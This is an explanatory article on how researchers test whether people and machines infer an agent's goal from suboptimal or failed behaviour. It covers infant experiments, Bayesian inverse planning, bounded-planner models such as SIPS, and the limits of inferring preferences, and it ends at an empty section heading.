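# Benchmarking goal inference from suboptimal and failed demonstrations

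## What it takes to infer a goal from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent. Planning researchers call it goal recognition. Inferring the goal is easy when the agent is competent and succeeds, because the result reveals the goal. People can also do it when the agent makes mistakes, and researchers have built tests of whether machines can too.

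In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers an animation of a mistake of this sort. An agent in a small maze wants a red gem that lies behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent should first collect the two other keys in the maze, but it uses a key on the first door and gets stuck at the second. The animation paused now and then so that the volunteers could pick the gem or gems they thought the agent wanted. On average, the 18 people in the analysis had settled on the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they knew by then that the agent would never reach it.

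The agent never holds the red gem in the animation. The onlookers needed some idea of how an agent that wanted the gem might make that mistake.

### Suboptimal, failed and partly observed behaviour

A goal is a condition the agent is trying to bring about, such as holding the red gem. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the agent's actions, or of the resulting states, that a tester shows to the system under test. Demonstrations can be imperfect in different ways, and many tests cover only one.

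A suboptimal demonstration is behaviour that pursues a goal less efficiently than possible, whether or not the agent reaches it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that heads for a blue gem and then has to turn back for a key to the second door. The agent walks further than necessary but can still get the gem.

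A failed demonstration ends without the agent reaching its goal. In another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, the agent uses up its first key to get closer to the blue gem before collecting the two other keys it needs, and can then no longer reach the gem. Someone who jabs at a button and misses has also failed, but can try again.

An observer may see only part of an agent's behaviour even when the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, the agent may walk an optimal route while a camera records only every third step. The observability of a demonstration is the share of its actions that the observer sees. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) compute how probable each goal is when the observer has only part of an execution.

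These properties can combine, and they are easy to confuse. A recording that stops halfway along an efficient route ends before the goal is reached, as a failed demonstration does, but the agent has made no mistake. A system can do well on these truncated recordings by assuming that the agent is taking an efficient route to a goal it can reach. The same assumption will mislead the system about the agent with the wasted key, so a high score on partly observed behaviour is little evidence that a system can infer goals from failed behaviour.

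### What infants do with a failed attempt

Much of the interest in the question comes from experiments with toddlers. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested children too young to describe what they had seen by letting them act it out. He built five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, a box with a recessed button and a stick for pressing it, and a cylinder with a string of beads to drop inside. He divided forty 18-month-olds into four groups of ten. One group saw an adult perform the target act with each object. Another saw the adult try and fail three times, for example by letting a hand slip off the end of the dumbbell or bringing the stick down beside the button. The adult gave no verbal or facial sign of failure. A control group watched the adult handle the objects for just as long without attempting the act, and a baseline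 group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

Children who had seen only failures produced the target act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done properly and 20% and 24% for the two control groups. In a second experiment, with 60 children and only the dumbbell, Meltzoff compared the adult with a mechanical device whose pincers pulled outward and slipped off in much the same way. Of the children who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. He concluded that toddlers interpret a person's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals and intentions.

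Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that children could work out what to do partly from the objects themselves, since a loop dangling next to a prong suggests hanging one on the other. They repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions with 19-month-olds and added one in which a screen hid the adult, so that the child saw each object only before and after the act. They also scored the child's first action separately, because a child who had understood the adult's aim should try to achieve it straight away.

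| What the child saw | Target acts within 20 s, Meltzoff | Target acts within 20 s, Huang and colleagues | Target act as first action, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Only the start and end states | – | 48% | 26% |
| An adult handling the objects | 20% | 25% | 12% |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Within the 20 seconds, failed attempts still led to more target acts than mere handling, so the basic effect was replicated, though it was weaker. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant for first actions. In a second experiment, the adult held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart once, without attempting anything. This worked about as well as a failed attempt, with 24 target acts in 50 trials compared with 22 in 50.

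With ten children per group, none of these comparisons is very precise. The behaviour itself seems real, since Bellagamba and Tomasello had also found it in 1999, in 72% of trials at 18 months, though seldom at 12 months. It is less clear what the behaviour shows about the child's mind. The same doubt applies to any machine test in which the scene allows only one sensible goal, because a system can then answer correctly while ignoring what the agent did.

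In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) used controls to address part of this problem. They gave 24 infants, again 18 months old, ten situations in which an adult was having trouble. In one, the adult tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. In the control, he bumped into the same doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet, so opening the doors would not have helped him. Each child saw five situations in the problem version and five in the control version, so each task compared 12 children with 12 others.

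The infants performed the helpful action significantly more often in the problem version in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. Most of the helping (84%) came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or said anything. The other four tasks showed no difference, which is hard to interpret because a child must both understand the adult's goal and want to help. Three young chimpanzees, tested on similar tasks, helped reliably only when a human was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand.

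Two related findings about infants have not held up in replications. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a study across many laboratories, found evidence against infants preferring a character who helps a struggling climber up a hill. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*, lists a failed attempt by Ganglmayer and colleagues in 2019, in which infants anticipated an agent's path rather than its goal. Neither project repeated the tasks used by Meltzoff or by Warneken and Tomasello, but the results are a reason for caution about how early the ability to infer goals appears. They do not affect the findings from adults watching the gem maze.

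### Why the outcome is not enough

An observer who sees a successful demonstration to the end can identify the goal by assuming it is whatever the agent achieved, however clumsy the route. A program that looks only at the last frame can therefore pass a test made up entirely of slow successes.

The rule is systematically wrong on failed demonstrations. It implies that Meltzoff's adult wants to drop beads on the table, and that the goal in the gem maze is to open a door. In the problem version of one of Warneken and Tomasello's tasks, a book slips off a stack as the adult tries to place it on top. In the control version, he puts it down beside the stack on purpose. The book ends up off the stack both times, so an observer has to look at how it got there to tell the two goals apart.

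Tan Zhi-Xuan warns in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an MIT CSAIL article, that AI systems might take people's failure to reach a goal as a sign that they never wanted it. An assistant that made this mistake would abandon the goal just when the person needed help with it.

### The problem stated formally

A goal inference problem has four parts: a domain, which fixes what actions exist and what they do; an initial state; a set of candidate goals; and a sequence of observations o₁, …, oₜ. The observer must assign each candidate a probability given the observations, and together these probabilities are called the posterior. Supplying the candidates in advance makes the task much easier than the one Meltzoff's toddlers faced, and Alanqary and colleagues explicitly leave aside how people come up with candidates.

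Many of the tests use domains written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state is a set of facts, such as that the agent holds a key and that a door is locked. Every action has preconditions and effects. Unlocking a door, for example, might require the agent to stand next to it with a key, and would leave the door open and the key gone. A goal is one or more facts to make true. Because the notation is formal, a general-purpose planning program can read the description and search for a plan, and a tester can compute whether a goal is still reachable.

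A tester can also give the same problem in words to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The tester describes the maze, lists the candidate goals, recounts the actions and asks which goal the agent was pursuing. The model then has to do its own state tracking, keeping a correct record of where things are and what has changed after each action. It may reach a correct answer by working out which goal explains the actions or by surface matching, such as choosing the last object the agent touched, and the tester can't tell which from the answer alone.

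Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed an account of how people solve the problem. On their account, observers expect others to plan approximately rationally, given what they believe about the world, and run this expectation backwards: from the actions to the goals that would have produced them. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(g | o₁…oₜ) = P(o₁…oₜ | g) × P(g) / Σ P(o₁…oₜ | g′) × P(g′)

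P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before any actions are observed. P(o₁…oₜ | g) is the likelihood, how probable the observations would be if g were the goal. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate goals and makes their probabilities add up to one. If some actions are missing from the record, the observer adds up the probabilities of every complete sequence that fits the recorded actions.

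Everything now hangs on the likelihood, and for that the observer needs a model of how agents act. The usual choice, which Alanqary and colleagues trace to Baker and colleagues among others, is the Boltzmann agent. It knows the value of every action and picks better ones with exponentially higher probability:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(α × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)])

The agent is in state s, and action a takes it to state s′. R is the immediate reward, which Alanqary and colleagues set to −1 for every action, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onward, given its goal g. In a simple maze, the bracket is therefore minus the number of steps the whole trip will take if it starts with a. α controls the noise. When α is zero, the agent acts at random and its behaviour carries no information about its goal. As α grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

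### A worked example

An agent stands in a corridor with a green gem three steps to its left and a blue gem three steps to its right. The two goals are equally probable at the start, and α is 1. If the agent wants the blue gem, the trip takes 3 steps if it first steps right and 5 if it first steps left. It therefore steps right with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.88, and left with probability about 0.12. If it wants the green gem, these probabilities are reversed.

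Now suppose that the agent goes left once and then right three times, which leaves it one step short of the blue gem. The posterior for blue is 0.12 after the first step, then rises to 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The false step counted against the true goal, but the later steps outweighed it, so inference with the Boltzmann agent handles a mistake like this well. If the recording had started after the false step, the posterior for blue would have ended at 0.998. Missing that step would have made the goal slightly easier to infer, but it would also have hidden the fact that the behaviour was suboptimal.

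The model handles dead ends very badly. For example, an agent holding one key might stand next to a locked door on the way to a red gem, where it can either unlock the door now or walk away. If it walks away, it can collect the other keys and reach the red gem in 10 steps. If it unlocks the door now, it can no longer reach the red gem, an outcome the model has to penalise heavily, for example with a value of −20. A yellow gem, which needs no key, is 4 steps away if the agent walks away immediately and 5 if it unlocks the door first.

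The agent unlocks the door. If its goal is the yellow gem, this wastes a little time, and the Boltzmann model gives the action a probability of e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴), about 0.27. If its goal is the red gem, this is a serious mistake that the agent could foresee, and the probability is e⁻²¹ / (e⁻²¹ + e⁻¹⁰), about 0.00002. With equal priors, the posterior favours yellow by about 16,000 to one. These numbers are invented, but Alanqary and colleagues found an error in the same direction in their maze. At the step where people became confident that the goal was the red gem, the Boltzmann model lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

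Methods from the planning literature can run into the same problem for a different reason. Ramírez and Geffner define the likelihood by the difference in cost between reaching the goal in a way that fits the observations and reaching it in a way that does not. Once the agent has made its goal unreachable, no plan that fits the observations reaches it, so there is no finite cost to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this family of methods assumes the goal is always achievable, and so cannot identify the likely goal after an irreversible failure.

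The error comes from the Boltzmann model, not from Bayes' rule. The model assumes that the agent foresees every consequence of its actions, so it can explain a mistake only as a random slip, and it gives a disastrous slip almost no probability. People do not see that far ahead, so suppose the observer believes instead that someone who wants the red gem and looks only a few steps ahead would use up the key on that door with probability 0.7. With everything else unchanged, the posterior for red becomes 0.72. This kind of model is called a bounded planner. It searches a limited way ahead, acts on the partial plan and then plans again.

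## Producing imperfect demonstrations with a known goal

A researcher can also run a bounded planner forwards to generate demonstrations. If its goal is the red gem, the planner will eventually waste a key, which gives the researcher a recorded failure with a known goal. Researchers can't be as certain of the goal if they watch strangers and guess afterwards, because guessing goals is the task under test. Most therefore start by giving a goal to a program or a person, and the way the attempt then goes wrong determines what the test can measure.

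### Random noise and slips

The simplest way to make a competent agent's demonstrations imperfect is to add random noise to its actions. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) adds noise to expert movements in simulated manipulation tasks, producing datasets in which 30% or 50% of the demonstrations fail. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) added noise to a simulated robot arm reaching for one of four targets. The goal label is certain because the arm's controller had a fixed target throughout. But the noise is unrelated to the target, whereas people's mistakes usually depend on what they are trying to do. A system can also average out the noise over a long enough recording, so success is weak evidence that it could make sense of a bad plan.

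Some added errors barely change the evidence about the goal. Elhadad and colleagues made a gridworld agent turn around on the spot before each action without changing its path. The behaviour is wasteful, but anyone who looks only at the squares the agent visits will see an efficient route.

An execution slip is a departure from what the agent intended to do. The simulated agent that Alanqary and colleagues describe follows a plan, but at each step the program has a small probability of replacing the planned action with a random alternative. The agent might drop a block in the wrong place or walk one step too far. The researcher knows both the goal and exactly which steps were mistakes. A disastrous slip is as likely as a harmless one, which is not true of a Boltzmann agent's errors. Slips do not cover cases where the agent correctly carries out a bad plan.

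### Errors in the plan, the goal or the beliefs

Limited lookahead produces bad plans. Alanqary and colleagues assume that an agent in the gem maze judges its progress by distance, as if the doors were open, so it sometimes wastes a key or has to turn back for one. In their other domain, Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and it sometimes covers a block it will need later. These errors look purposeful and depend on the goal, which makes them much more informative than jitter. However, they also depend on the researcher's choice of distance estimate.

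The goal label can become doubtful if the agent's lookahead is very short. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated myopic agent in a grid where several squares carry rewards. The agent goes straight to a small reward nearby because the largest one lies beyond its horizon. The distant square is the best one under the reward function, but the agent never tried to get there.

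An agent can also lose track of its goal. Alanqary and colleagues simulate this in Block Words by letting the program temporarily replace the target word with a scrambled version, so that an agent that wants "pear" builds "paer" and perhaps corrects it later. The label is still the original word. But shuffling letters is a crude model of how people misspell, and it can produce a different real word. One of the 24 orderings of the letters in "pear" is "reap", and an agent that builds "reap" by mistake looks just like one that wanted it.

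An agent with false beliefs plans well, but from a wrong model of the world. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. The label must then include both the goal and the belief, because the walk makes sense only with both. Shah and colleagues simulated mistaken beliefs about risk. Their overconfident agent walks right past dangerous squares, and their underconfident agent takes a long way round to avoid them. In both cases the agent's planning is otherwise sound, but people's planning seldom is.

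Such errors do not always make the goal harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe an agent near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational agent backs away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it wants. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The number of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

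Habits are deviations that repeat. Elhadad and colleagues imagine a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park, although another route is just as short. In a grid version with two goals, their agent went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. Anyone who knew the habit could identify the goal from the first few steps. A recogniser trained by trial and error to reach each goal, with no examples of the habit, scored between about 0.3 and 0.5 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, which was roughly chance. Their own systems, trained on demonstrations containing the habit, scored 1. Neither route was longer than necessary, so the experiment tests knowledge of a particular agent more than tolerance of mistakes.

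Temptation is a regularity that does leave the agent worse off. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Evans and colleagues built an agent with this pattern of preferences. It sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. "Café" and "donut shop" are both defensible labels for its goal at different moments of the walk, and the researcher has to decide in advance which one to use.

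### Recordings of people

Another method is to assign goals to people and record what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this with five volunteers, who each produced 30 recordings. The errors are real, and the assigned goal serves as the label. This label is slightly less reliable than a goal set in a program, because a volunteer may misread the instruction or care more about finishing quickly. Researchers also can't get a particular mistake on demand, so they may need many recordings to collect a few interesting failures.

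Volunteers also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer preferences by watching someone who is still learning a task. They prove guarantees for some inference methods when the learner improves in specified ways, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. A volunteer's first and thirtieth mazes may need different models of error, so a dataset should at least keep the order of the recordings.

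Actors can produce failures on demand, as the adult in Meltzoff's experiments did by pretending to try to press a button and missing. The label is the goal the actor pretended to have. Because the actor meant to fail, the performance may contain cues that a real failure would lack.

Accidents caught on video are more varied than anything a simulator can produce. But nobody assigned the goals, so annotators have to infer them from the footage. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with the annotators' beliefs about what the person wanted.

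### Why the kind of error matters

Evans and colleagues show how much can hang on a single detour. An agent called Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a shorter one would have taken her past a donut shop. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation of the detour | What Beth wants |
|---|---|
| She knows that she would give in at the donut shop | The café, although donuts tempt her |
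| She thought that the noodle shop on the longer route was open | Noodles, with the café as second choice |
| She likes a long walk | The walk as well as the meal |
| She went the wrong way by accident | Probably the café, with no sign of temptation |

The researchers asked a total of 120 people to rate explanations of this walk and of the one that ended in the donut shop. Those who saw Beth's detour rated the avoidance of temptation highest. It helped a good deal that they knew she had accurate information and had already seen her choose the café twice. Without that background, the walk would not have ruled out the noodles as her goal.

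The size of an error can help distinguish a slip from bad planning. Alanqary and colleagues point out that someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for their keys seems to have slipped, while someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first seems to have planned badly. They designed their recordings with this in mind. Even so, the bad plans in Block Words took only one or two actions to undo, which the researchers suspect is why a model with only action noise matched people's judgements well there.

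Shah and colleagues tested reward inference when the observer assumes the wrong kind of error. They inferred rewards from simulated agents in small grids, planned a route using the inferred rewards, and calculated how much of the available reward the route collected. With a method that assumed a near-perfect planner, the route collected 98% when the agent was optimal, between 87% and 99% when the agent was myopic, tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and 9% when the agent was a Boltzmann agent.

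Systematic bias probably looks harmless in these results only because the biased agents often reached the best square. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually gets there reveals where that square is, however odd its route. The pattern might well reverse in a test where biased agents fail to reach it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate an agent's goal from its skill and irrationality. The paper describes an agent by a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

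Suppose a corridor has a green gem at its left end and a blue gem at its right end, and an agent always walks right. It might want the blue gem and plan well, want the green gem and always do the worst possible thing to get it, or want nothing and follow a rule that says "walk right". Swapping the gems would show whether the agent follows that fixed rule, but not whether it follows a longer rule that lists what to do in each layout. No number of layouts would distinguish the agent that wants green and does the worst possible thing from the one that wants blue and plans well, because both would always head for blue.

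The general proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. More data cannot help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

Preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both what the agent wants and how it plans adds little more than two minus signs to that program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. The explanation with no goal is also very short, because it contains little beyond the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person to be longer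 than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. This is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account, but the minus-sign problem does not depend on it.

Some of the rival explanations are plausible. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites.

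### What could supply the missing assumptions

People make judgements like these all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" which they did not get from observing behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Benchmarks usually build some of them in. For example, the gem maze lists three gems as candidate goals and leaves out "wants to get stuck at the second door", and its instructions imply that the agent is trying to succeed.

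Fairly weak assumptions can greatly improve reward inference. Shah and colleagues tried to learn an agent's planner and rewards together, assuming that the agent plans in the same way across similar grids. When they started from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, the inferred rewards led to 86% of the available reward on average. Without that starting point, the figure was 3%, about what one would expect from the impossibility result.

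Another approach is to learn from examples with known goals. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network on behaviour paired with the true rewards, without specifying how the behaviour came about. In one task, a simulated arm gestured towards the place where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method relies on new behaviour coming from the same distribution as the training examples, so it has no guarantee of correctly interpreting a new kind of gesture or mistake.

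Language models might supply the assumptions more broadly. A grandmaster who makes a weak move in a title match has probably made a mistake, but the same move against a small child may be deliberate. Nothing on the board distinguishes the two cases, but people have written a great deal about matches, children and why people do things, and language models learn from that text. The theorem still holds, because this information comes from outside the observed behaviour. However, the example suggests that the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice, at least in situations that people often write about. Language models have less text to draw on for an abstract maze of keys and gems. If a language model also writes the answer key, a test of similar models will mainly measure whether they share its assumptions.

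### When the generator and the solver share a model

The same problem arises with simulated agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the suboptimal demonstrations for their main accuracy test with a bounded planner, and their solver assumed the same planner with the same settings when inferring goals. The solver's likelihoods were therefore correct by construction. Given enough computing time, no other method could do better on average, and a method that assumed Boltzmann agents started at a disadvantage. Such a result shows that the inference procedure works, but it cannot show that people or any other agents make mistakes the way the planner does.

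Learned systems can get the same advantage through their training data. In the noisy gridworld test, Elhadad and colleagues made ten demonstrations per goal, trained their systems on seven and tested them on the other three. The perfect score on the park habit also came from systems that had been trained on it. These results support their claim that a recogniser can learn an agent's quirks from examples, but don't show that it could handle quirks missing from its training data. They acknowledge that their models of bias are synthetic.

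Alanqary and colleagues' recordings overlap with their model in a subtler way. The researchers designed the recordings by hand and compared the model with human judgements, so no single program both set and solved the problems. But the recordings contained mistaken goals, plans and actions, which are exactly the errors the model can represent, and nobody in them held a false belief.

The remedy is to test on errors that the solver's designer did not choose. A researcher can change the generator's settings, use a different planner, or leave one kind of error out of training, for example by training on slips and testing on false beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did some of this by also testing their solver on demonstrations from differently configured planners, optimal and Boltzmann agents, and five volunteers. Human recordings are the best check because nobody specified the process that produced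 them. But five people are too few to represent the range of human error, and they solved puzzles from domains the researchers chose.

### Checks on each demonstration

Even when the researcher knows the goal for certain, a recording may not contain enough information for an observer to infer it. For example, if a faulty arm reached for the same central point whatever its target, no observer could identify the target from the movement. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their method coped far better with "invertible" errors, where each goal led to distinguishable behaviour. One of their arms reached for the mirror image of its target, so anyone who knew the rule could work out the target even though the arm reached for the wrong place.

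To check this, a researcher can run the generator many times for every candidate goal and compare how often each goal produces the recorded behaviour. In the earlier example of the wasted key, the posterior probability of the red gem was 0.72, so even an ideal observer would choose the wrong gem for 28% of such recordings. The researcher can extend such a recording, drop it, or accept a probability distribution over the goals as the correct answer.

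The next check is whether people who haven't seen the label agree on the goal. If they split evenly, the recording is ambiguous to people, regardless of the generator's probabilities. If they agree on the wrong goal, the recording is misleading, and an assistant that interpreted it as people do would be marked wrong. The panel should be varied, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

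People are less reliable at identifying what went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two recordings they had watched. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the gem maze and 70% in Block Words, and nobody reported a mistake that wasn't there. But participants correctly identified action slips only 20% of the time. The label for the type of error should therefore come from the generator, and a recording shouldn't be discarded just because a panel can identify its goal but not the type of error.

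Finally, the researcher should check whether the agent could still have reached its goal. In a PDDL domain, the failure is irreversible if an exhaustive search from the last recorded state finds no plan. Irreversible failures can occur in the gem maze, but not in Block Words, where the agent can always unstack the blocks. A Block Words demonstration can therefore fail only by stopping early, and it may look much like a successful one that was cut short.

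The search is worth running for every candidate goal, not only the true one. If the true goal is the only unreachable gem in every failed recording, a system can get full marks by always choosing the unreachable gem. The test also needs recordings in which the agent spends a key, loses access to one gem and then collects a different gem, which is the one it wanted.

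## Inverse planning as the reference solution

A goal label lets a tester mark an answer right or wrong, but it doesn't show how good an answer the evidence allowed. An inverse planner can help because it calculates a probability for each goal from explicit assumptions about the agent. The main one designed to handle failed plans is Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built around a bounded planner.

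### The simulated agent

SIPS assumes that the process below generated every demonstration. Here g is the goal and, at time t, pₜ is the agent's plan, aₜ the agent's action, sₜ the true state and oₜ what the observer sees. The sign ~ marks a random draw.

| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| The agent has a goal | g ~ P(g) |
| It makes, extends or keeps a plan | pₜ ~ P(pₜ given sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) |
| It takes the planned action | aₜ ~ P(aₜ given sₜ, pₜ) |
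| The world changes | sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ given sₜ, aₜ) |
| The observer sees the result, perhaps with errors | oₜ₊₁ ~ P(oₜ₊₁ given sₜ₊₁) |

The goal affects the actions only through the plan, and that is where the agent's limits come in. Whenever the agent needs to plan, it first draws a search budget η, the largest number of states it will examine before it stops and acts:

η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

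In effect, the agent tosses a biased coin after each state. The coin lands heads with probability q, and the agent gives up at the r-th tails. The average budget is r × q / (1 − q), or 38 states with the usual settings of r = 2 and q = 0.95. About one budget in ten is below 10 states and about 4% reach 100, so the same agent may plan much more carefully at some moments than at others.

The agent spends its budget on a noisy version of A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising states first. Each state s has an estimated total cost f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c is the number of steps needed to get there and h is a quick estimate, called a heuristic, of the distance still to go. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest total next. The noisy version picks one at random, with probability

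P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

With γ at its usual value of 0.1, the search picks a state that looks one step worse than another only about 1/22,000 as often. Most of the simulated agent's mistakes must therefore come from the small budget and the crude heuristic. When γ is 0.5, the ratio is about 1/7, so the search is more random.

When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it picked, even if that state is far from the goal. It replans when it reaches the end of this partial plan, or sooner if something unexpected happens. In the gem maze, the usual heuristic is the straight grid distance to the gem, which ignores walls and doors. A short search therefore often ends just past the first door, and the agent uses its key to get there.

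The heuristic also gives the agent a direction when the gem is too far away for the search to reach. Some earlier models of short-sighted agents gave no value to anything beyond a fixed horizon, so an agent with a distant goal had no reason to prefer one step over another.

### Running the model backwards

To infer the goal, the observer has to consider every plan the agent might have had:

P(g | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(g) × Σ ∏ P(oᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ₊₁) × P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ₋₁, g)

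The product runs over the time steps, and the sum covers every possible sequence of states, actions and plans. There are far too many sequences to add up, so SIPS approximates the sum with a limited number of guesses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and an imagined history of an agent pursuing it.

SIPS draws the particles' goals from the prior and gives each particle the same weight. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends every particle by one step. This takes almost no computation if the particle's plan already covers that step. Otherwise, SIPS draws a new budget and searches again. SIPS is fast mainly because it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

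SIPS then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if the particle's imagined state were the true one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow small errors in the observer's view of the agent's position, and a 5% chance of error in each true-or-false fact. If a particle puts the agent one square away from where it was seen, its weight is divided by about 3,000, and each wrong fact divides it by 19. A goal's posterior probability is its particles' share of the total weight.

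After a while, a few particles usually hold most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted particles that would be about as informative as the current set. If it falls below a quarter of the total number of particles, SIPS resamples by drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, which tends to duplicate good guesses and remove bad ones.

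Resampling can eliminate a goal that later turns out to be correct, so SIPS also "rejuvenates" the particles by proposing changes to them. Sometimes it proposes a new goal and a new history, favouring goals close to the agent's latest position. Other times it keeps the goal and replans from roughly where the imagined path left the observed one. SIPS uses a standard statistical rule to accept or reject each change, based on how well the old and new histories fit the observations and how likely it was to propose each of them.

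### The wasted key, step by step

In the earlier example, an agent with one key stood next to a locked door. It wanted either the red gem, which it could reach only by collecting other keys first, or the yellow gem, which it could reach without a key. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that SIPS has ten equally weighted particles for each gem and that the agent unlocks the door.

Seven of the ten red particles drew small budgets, and their plans began with unlocking the door. The other three searched far enough to find that the agent should fetch the other keys, so they predicted it would walk away. Three of the yellow particles also planned to unlock the door, after a poor search. A particle that predicted walking away has the agent on the wrong square, the door still locked and the key still in hand, which cuts its weight to about a millionth. Only seven red and three yellow particles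 keep non-negligible weight, so the posterior for red is 0.70.

Next, the agent walks through the door. Six of the seven red plans already contain this move, while the three yellow plans turn back. Almost all the weight is now on red, and the effective sample size has fallen to 6 out of 20. If it drops below 5, SIPS will resample, and every yellow particle will probably disappear. If the agent then turned around and headed for the yellow gem, only rejuvenation could bring that goal back.

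The exact posteriors show how a Boltzmann observer and a bounded-planner observer would differ if the agent took two more steps away from the yellow gem. In this table, an agent that wants yellow behaves the same way under both models. A bounded planner that wants red unlocks the door with probability 0.7, as before, and then takes each further step towards the red gem with probability 0.9.

| What the agent has just done | Posterior for red, Boltzmann observer | Posterior for red, bounded-planner observer |
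|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unlocked the door | 0.00006 | 0.72 |
| Taken one step through it | 0.0003 | 0.95 |
| Taken a second step | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Taken a third step | 0.005 | 0.999 |

The Boltzmann observer almost rules out red at the moment of the mistake, because it assumes that the agent knew the consequences. The later steps don't help much. Once the red gem is out of reach, going forwards and going back are equally useless to an agent that wants it, so each has probability 0.5. The steps still count slightly in favour of red because they lead away from yellow, but it would take seven of them to make red the more probable goal. If the yellow gem were out of reach too, every action would be equally probable under both goals and the posterior would stop changing.

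The bounded planner avoids this problem because it doesn't need a complete route to the gem. It keeps moving to wherever the heuristic rates best, which is near the second door, so the model predicts that the agent will go there and get stuck.

The size of the Boltzmann observer's error depends on how heavily it penalises failure. The table uses the earlier penalty of −20. In the baseline that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested, reaching the goal is worth 1, reduced by 10% for each step, so an agent that fails loses at most 1. With those values, unlocking the door would lower the probability of red only to about 0.46 when α is 1 and about 0.25 when α is 5. The inference would still shift in the wrong direction, but it would be uncertain rather than badly wrong.

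### Two real comparisons on failed plans

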